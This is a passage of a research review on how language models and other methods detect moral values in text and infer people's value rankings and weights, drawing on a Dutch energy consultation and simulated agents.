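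Two studies of the Twitter corpus, published a month apart, seem to contradict each other. In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that prompted models missed much of the moral content and did clearly worse than a fine-tuned classifier. In August, Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, reported that such models typically rank among the top 25% of human annotators. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and merged each virtue with its vice. They differed mainly in how they defined the correct answer. The July study counted a value as present if any annotator had marked it, while the August study estimated each annotator's reliability and weighted their answers accordingly.

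| Value pair | Cases Claude missed, July | Cases Claude missed, August |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 58.3% | 14.7% |
| Care | 25.4% | 7.2% |
| Fairness | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Loyalty | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Purity | 64.6% | 7.8% |

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers handled disagreement among annotators. The July rule also favoured the fine-tuned classifier, which could learn from its training data that one annotator's opinion was enough, while Claude could not. The August method was biased too, because the researchers included each language model among the annotators when estimating the correct labels, which gave the model some influence over the labels used to judge it.

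In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compared fine-tuned and prompted systems on the Twitter corpus and on five datasets that none of the fine-tuned systems had trained on, including debate arguments, short moral scenarios and Brazilian Instagram comments. The last column averages the F1-scores on those five datasets. The scores use merged pairs of values, so they cannot be compared with the BERT scores from 2022.

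| System | Method | Twitter corpus | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mformer | Fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| CHARM (Fu and Rizoiu's own) | Fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| MoVa | Prompted | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 32B | Prompted | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning gives a large advantage on familiar tweets, but most of it disappears on other kinds of text. For a new topic with no labelled examples, a good prompt does about as well as the best fine-tuned system tested here, though neither does very well.

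In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) found that adding short definitions of relevant values and explanations of how they differ helped more dependably than supplying more text or using larger models. They labelled sentences from news articles and political manifestos with 19 of Schwartz's refined values. Supplying the whole document improved fine-tuned classifiers by 2.5 to 3.8 macro points but did not consistently help prompted models, and larger models were not always better. An Axies list already includes a defining goal for each value, which a team could put straight into a prompt.

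Models also make systematic mistakes. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could pick the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. The best model chose correctly 85.9% of the time, and the average across 20 models was 68.3%. In about half of the errors, the model chose a value next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but made the reverse mistake only 2.9% of the time. In a consultation, the first mistake would make people who care about everyone seem to care mainly about those close to them.

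### Predicting how people will read a text

If readers legitimately disagree, a classifier could still flag the texts they are likely to disagree on. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), which Siebert co-wrote, tested two approaches using eight values and four annotators. Training a model to predict disagreement directly achieved an F1-score of up to 0.80. Predicting each annotator's labels and then checking whether they differed reached only 0.36, below the 0.51 from random guessing. A team could use the direct method to decide which texts need more annotators, or a moderator could use it to decide when to ask a participant what she meant.

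Predicting which values a particular person will see in a text is much harder. For *Taking a SEAT* (2025), Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, including Siebert and Liscio, asked five computer science students to label 50 motivations from the Dutch energy consultation with any of 54 values, which the researchers then grouped into 20 broader ones. The students agreed about as often as they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.014). They also labelled each text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, the four dimensions that give SEAT its name. The researchers then tested whether these labels helped a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each student's value labels.

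With no information about the student, the model's average F1-score was 0.217. Adding only one of the four dimensions did not improve it overall. Giving the model all four, for the text in question and nine similar ones, raised the average to about 0.35. The best result for any student was 0.444. That student knew more about value theory than the others, and so may have labelled the texts more consistently.

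The improvement is real but hard to use, because the method needs the person's own reading of the text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic. Someone willing to provide all that could just as easily say which values she sees in the text. In a consultation, the writer's own reading matters most, and none of the five students could supply it.

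## Estimating how a person ranks the values

The value labels on a person's motivation show which values she mentioned, but not which matters most to her. The 2022 paper that Siebert led and its 2025 extension estimate each participant's ranking from the options she chose and the reasons she gave, and both have to settle whether choices or reasons count for more when they conflict.

### Why choices are not enough

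In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a citizen supports a solar panel subsidy that policy-makers associate with sustainability, but explains her support only by economic efficiency. Someone who saw only her choice might infer that she was motivated by sustainability, and would not notice that her explanation suggests a different value.

Watching her make more choices might not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour $\pi$, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants.

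Someone who buys solar panels may want them and act rationally. She may instead want to avoid them and always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and simply behave this way. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last two, even though they sound absurd, because "she does the opposite of what she wants" is simpler to state than a realistic account of human biases. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply.

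The Delft group bases its assumption on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing treats considerations about it as reasons when she decides what to do. Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice, who values online privacy. She may still post a photo of her conference talk because she cares more about recognition on that occasion. But if she never treats privacy as a reason in any relevant discussion, she probably doesn't value it. The researchers infer that if people weigh their values when choosing, those values should appear in the reasons they give. When choices and motivations conflict, they prioritize the motivations.

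This is a reasonable answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it depends mostly on the assumption. Writing a comment is also behaviour, and people can write what sounds respectable. The group's methods also require more than Scheffler's account provides. *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* describes valuing a relationship as, in part, a disposition to treat the other person's needs as reasons for action. Someone can have such a disposition without mentioning it in a comment, perhaps because she thinks it is obvious that public money should be well spent.

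The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements come more from intuition than from reasoning, which raises a different difficulty. Liscio and colleagues respond that they treat valuing as deliberative because they want to support public participation, not model how individuals make moral decisions.

### The value-option matrix

The data are the points and the 3,229 motivations from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Four annotators marked words in the motivations that related to values and agreed on a list of 18, without using Axies. The researchers kept values with at least 250 labels, except "necessity", which they considered poorly formulated. That left five:

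- cost-effectiveness
- nature and landscape
- leadership, meaning that someone takes charge of the energy system
- cooperation
- self-determination, meaning that residents make their own decisions about renewable energy

These five have 2,098 labels in total, so more than a third of the motivations mention none of them.

To calculate a ranking from points, the researchers need to know which values each option serves. They record this in a value-option matrix, which contains a 1 if a value is relevant to an option and a 0 if it isn't. Everyone starts with the same matrix, in which a value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option are labelled with that value. The table shows the matrix from the 2025 extension, with the number of labels in brackets.

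| Value | 1: Municipality leads | 2: Inhabitants do it | 3: Market decides | 4: Large-scale sites | 5: Storage | 6: Major supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
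| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

Some labels may add little information beyond the option itself. About three quarters of the leadership labels belong to the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and a similar share of the self-determination labels belong to the option in which inhabitants act for themselves.

### Five methods

The choices-only method gives each value the points of every option to which it is relevant. If $VO$ is the matrix and $C$ the list of points, the scores are

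$$U = VO \times C^{T}$$

In the paper's example, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Leadership is relevant to the first three, so it scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60. The other scores are 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature and landscape, and 30 for self-determination.

The motivations-only method ignores the points and counts how many of the participant's motivations mention each value.

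Tie-breaking starts from an existing ranking. If two values are tied and the participant mentions only one of them in her motivations, that one moves ahead.

Another method corrects the matrix when a motivation conflicts with the ranking. Suppose the participant in the example gives leadership as her only reason for assigning 30 points to option 3. The choices-only ranking puts cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape above leadership, so the method assumes that none of these three values was relevant to her support for option 3. It sets their cells in the option 3 column to 0 and recalculates the scores.

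| Value | Choices only | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cooperation falls from second place to fourth. Leadership, the only value she mentioned, rises just one place, because the method can subtract points from other values but cannot add any to hers. Nature and landscape, which she never mentioned, now ties for first because it had no points from option 3 to lose.

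The published pseudocode also differs from the description, in which only values that a participant leaves out lose their relevance. Taken literally, the pseudocode would also remove a value that the participant mentioned if another value in the same motivation had a lower rank. Other researchers can check which version Liscio and colleagues ran, because the code is published.

The last method compares motivations for different options. If a participant gives leadership as the motivation for option 1 and self-determination as the motivation for option 2, the method removes self-determination from option 1 and leadership from option 2. In the example, leadership would fall from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, and the order would stay the same. Only values a participant has mentioned can lose points this way, which seems to work against the aim of giving priority to motivations.

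The researchers also combined the methods by first comparing motivations across options, then correcting conflicts between choices and motivations, and finally breaking ties. If someone gives all her points to option 6 and cites leadership as her reason, the corrections leave every value with a score of 0, and only tie-breaking puts leadership first. For the 500 participants who wrote nothing, the combined method gives the same ranking as choices alone.

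### Comparing the rankings with human judgement

Two evaluators familiar with the consultation read participants' choices and motivations without seeing the estimated rankings. For each pair of values, they indicated which one the participant preferred, that the participant valued both equally, or that they couldn't tell. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281. The main results use only the 122 comparisons on which the evaluators agreed, fewer than half of those they both judged.

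Liscio and colleagues report that the combined method matched the agreed judgements 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Choices alone therefore matched at most 38% of them, since no method can match more than 100%. The 2022 paper reported a larger ratio, 3.31. Its matrix marked cooperation as relevant to option 4 although that pairing had only 17 labels, and correcting that cell may explain part of the difference.

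Motivations alone did almost as well as the combined method. The method that compares motivations across options did slightly worse than choices alone, perhaps because it takes points only from values that people mentioned.

The choices-only method was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it scores 100 for every participant and always comes first or ties for first. All five values are relevant to options 1 and 2, which together received just over half of the points on average. A resident who gives all their points to municipal leadership (option 1) therefore gets the same five-way tie as one who gives them all to residents' own initiatives (option 2). Using the label counts would have separated them easily, since leadership has 349 labels for option 1 and 40 for option 2, while self-determination has 35 and 305. Liscio and colleagues suggest replacing the binary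 matrix in future work. Until someone tests a graded one, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reading motivations and how much from the baseline's crude treatment of choices.

The researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods differed, so the 2.64 applies to disputed cases. More importantly, evaluators judged the rankings in place of the participants. The evaluators had read the motivations, so it's unsurprising that they agreed more often with methods that use motivations. The experiment shows that these methods come closer to what an informed reader would conclude, but no participant checked whether her own ranking was right.

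Methods with similar scores can lead to different conclusions about the population. The table lists the values by average rank, though some neighbouring values do not differ significantly.

| Method | Average order, most important first |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation, self-determination, leadership |
| Motivations only | Leadership, cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination, cooperation |
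| Combined | Cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, self-determination, leadership, cooperation |

An official who used only motivations would conclude that residents care most about leadership, but the combined method ranks leadership fourth. The evaluators' judgements give little basis for choosing between the two results.

### Whom to question first

A conflict between a participant's choices and motivations may mean that the classifier misread a text or that the participant was inconsistent. Asking her could help in either case, since she could correct the label or reconsider her choice. But an agent can't question everyone, so the 2025 extension adds a strategy of first asking the people whose choices-only and motivations-only rankings differ most.

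The researchers measure the difference with the Kemeny distance:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\lvert x_{jk} - y_{jk}\rvert$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is 1 if the first ranking puts value $j$ above value $k$, −1 if it puts it below, and 0 if they tie, and $y_{jk}$ is the same for the second ranking. Each pair the rankings put in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. With five values, the maximum distance is 20.

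The participant in the earlier example mentioned only leadership, so her motivations-only ranking puts leadership first and ties the other four values. The ranking based on her choices puts three values above leadership, which adds 6 to the distance between the two rankings. The six pairs among the other four values are tied in the first ranking but not in the second, which adds another 6, for a total distance of 12.

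The researchers tested the strategy by simulating the questioning with labels that annotators had already supplied. They trained a Dutch language model on the motivations of 10% of the available participants, then added the labels of 39 more people in each of five rounds. They compared the strategy with choosing 39 people at random and with choosing the 145 motivations the model was least certain about.

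The strategy did no better than random selection. All three approaches improved the classifier at about the same rate and came close to its best F1-score, 0.64, with roughly 30% of the motivations. The estimated rankings improved at similar rates too.

Liscio and colleagues suggest that the classifier's accuracy mattered more than the choice of participants, and that the distance may be a poor way to choose whom to ask. The way the distance is calculated supports the second explanation. If a person's motivations mention none of the five values, the ranking estimated from them is a five-way tie. If her choices produce a ranking with no ties, the distance between the two rankings is 10, which is above the average of 8.0 even though her motivations don't contradict her choices. The strategy also tended to select people who had written fewer motivations than average. Counting only the pairs of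 values that the two rankings put in opposite order would identify real contradictions, but the researchers did not test this.

### What the rankings leave out

Each ranking is a total order, which means that any two values must be either ranked or tied. A person who finds nature and self-determination impossible to compare has no way to express that. The researchers accept this partly because combining incomplete rankings fairly is difficult. (The extension's literature review says that it uses partially ordered preferences, but its formal definition requires a total order.)

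The annotators also labelled a value only when it supported a choice, although a choice can harm a value too. Suppose a resident gives no points to large-scale generation because she wants to protect the landscape. The matrix marks nature and landscape as relevant to that option, so withholding her points lowers the score of the value she was defending. Liscio and colleagues propose labels that distinguish support from harm.

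All the results come from one completed survey. In a continuing consultation, repeated corrections could gradually fill the matrix with zeros, because they only change ones to zeros. The combined method already reduced the average number of ones from 21 to 15.71. The researchers warn that later rounds could accidentally override earlier results, and suggest starting from an earlier consultation or from participants' own reports of their values.

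### From individual rankings to shared rules

A municipality still needs one policy for people with different rankings. For combining them, Siebert and colleagues point to work by Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues, who use $\ell_p$-regression. In a simple version, each person $i$ gives a value the weight $a_i$, and the shared weight $x$ minimizes

$$\sum_i \lvert x-a_i\rvert^p$$

Suppose two residents give leadership a weight of 0.9 and a third gives it 0. With $p = 1$, the shared weight is 0.9 and the third resident has no influence. With $p = 2$, it is the average, 0.6. Increasing $p$ further gives the minority more influence, and the shared weight approaches 0.45, halfway between the extremes.

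The next task is to turn the shared preferences into norms. Serramia and colleagues choose the set of norms that best fits an ordered list of values, while Montes and Sierra judge norms by the outcomes they produce. Both approaches require someone to specify how norms affect values, information that a ranking of residents' values does not include.

A ranking also omits how much more one value matters than another. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted twice, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway. Someone who knew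 only that she ranked efficiency first would probably have predicted the city route.

### Learning values from sequences of actions

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate such weights without using written reasons. Their method takes a list of values and uses comparisons of action sequences to learn what each value means in a given setting. It then estimates the weights each agent gives the values through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour.

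They tested the method on simulated agents. In the first simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The method recovered their weights almost exactly, estimating 0.201 and 0.800, for example, for an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

The second simulation used a road network based on Shanghai's, with sustainability, comfort and efficiency as the values. The method reproduced every driver's routes but not always the weights behind them:

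| Weights | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's actual weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average learned weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

This driver did not care about sustainability, but faster roads often used less fuel, so her routes partly resembled those of someone who did. This is the same problem as in the solar panel example, but here the researchers knew the true answer. The average learned weights still put the three values in the right order and correctly predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between randomly chosen pairs of routes. An error in the weights would matter more if the city introduced a fast road that used a lot of fuel.

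The method also depends on strong assumptions. All agents must understand each value in roughly the same way, none may want to work against a value, and their choices must follow rationally from their weights. Assuming rationality avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's objection by fixing the planner in advance. The assumption holds for these agents because the researchers programmed them to be rational. When estimating the weights, the researchers also gave the algorithm each agent's complete decision rule instead of a sample of its behaviour. Real drivers take wrong turns and follow habits, and a resident consulted once about energy policy supplies far less evidence than a complete decision rule. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested a similar method on real data about single choices, but not yet on real sequences of decisions.
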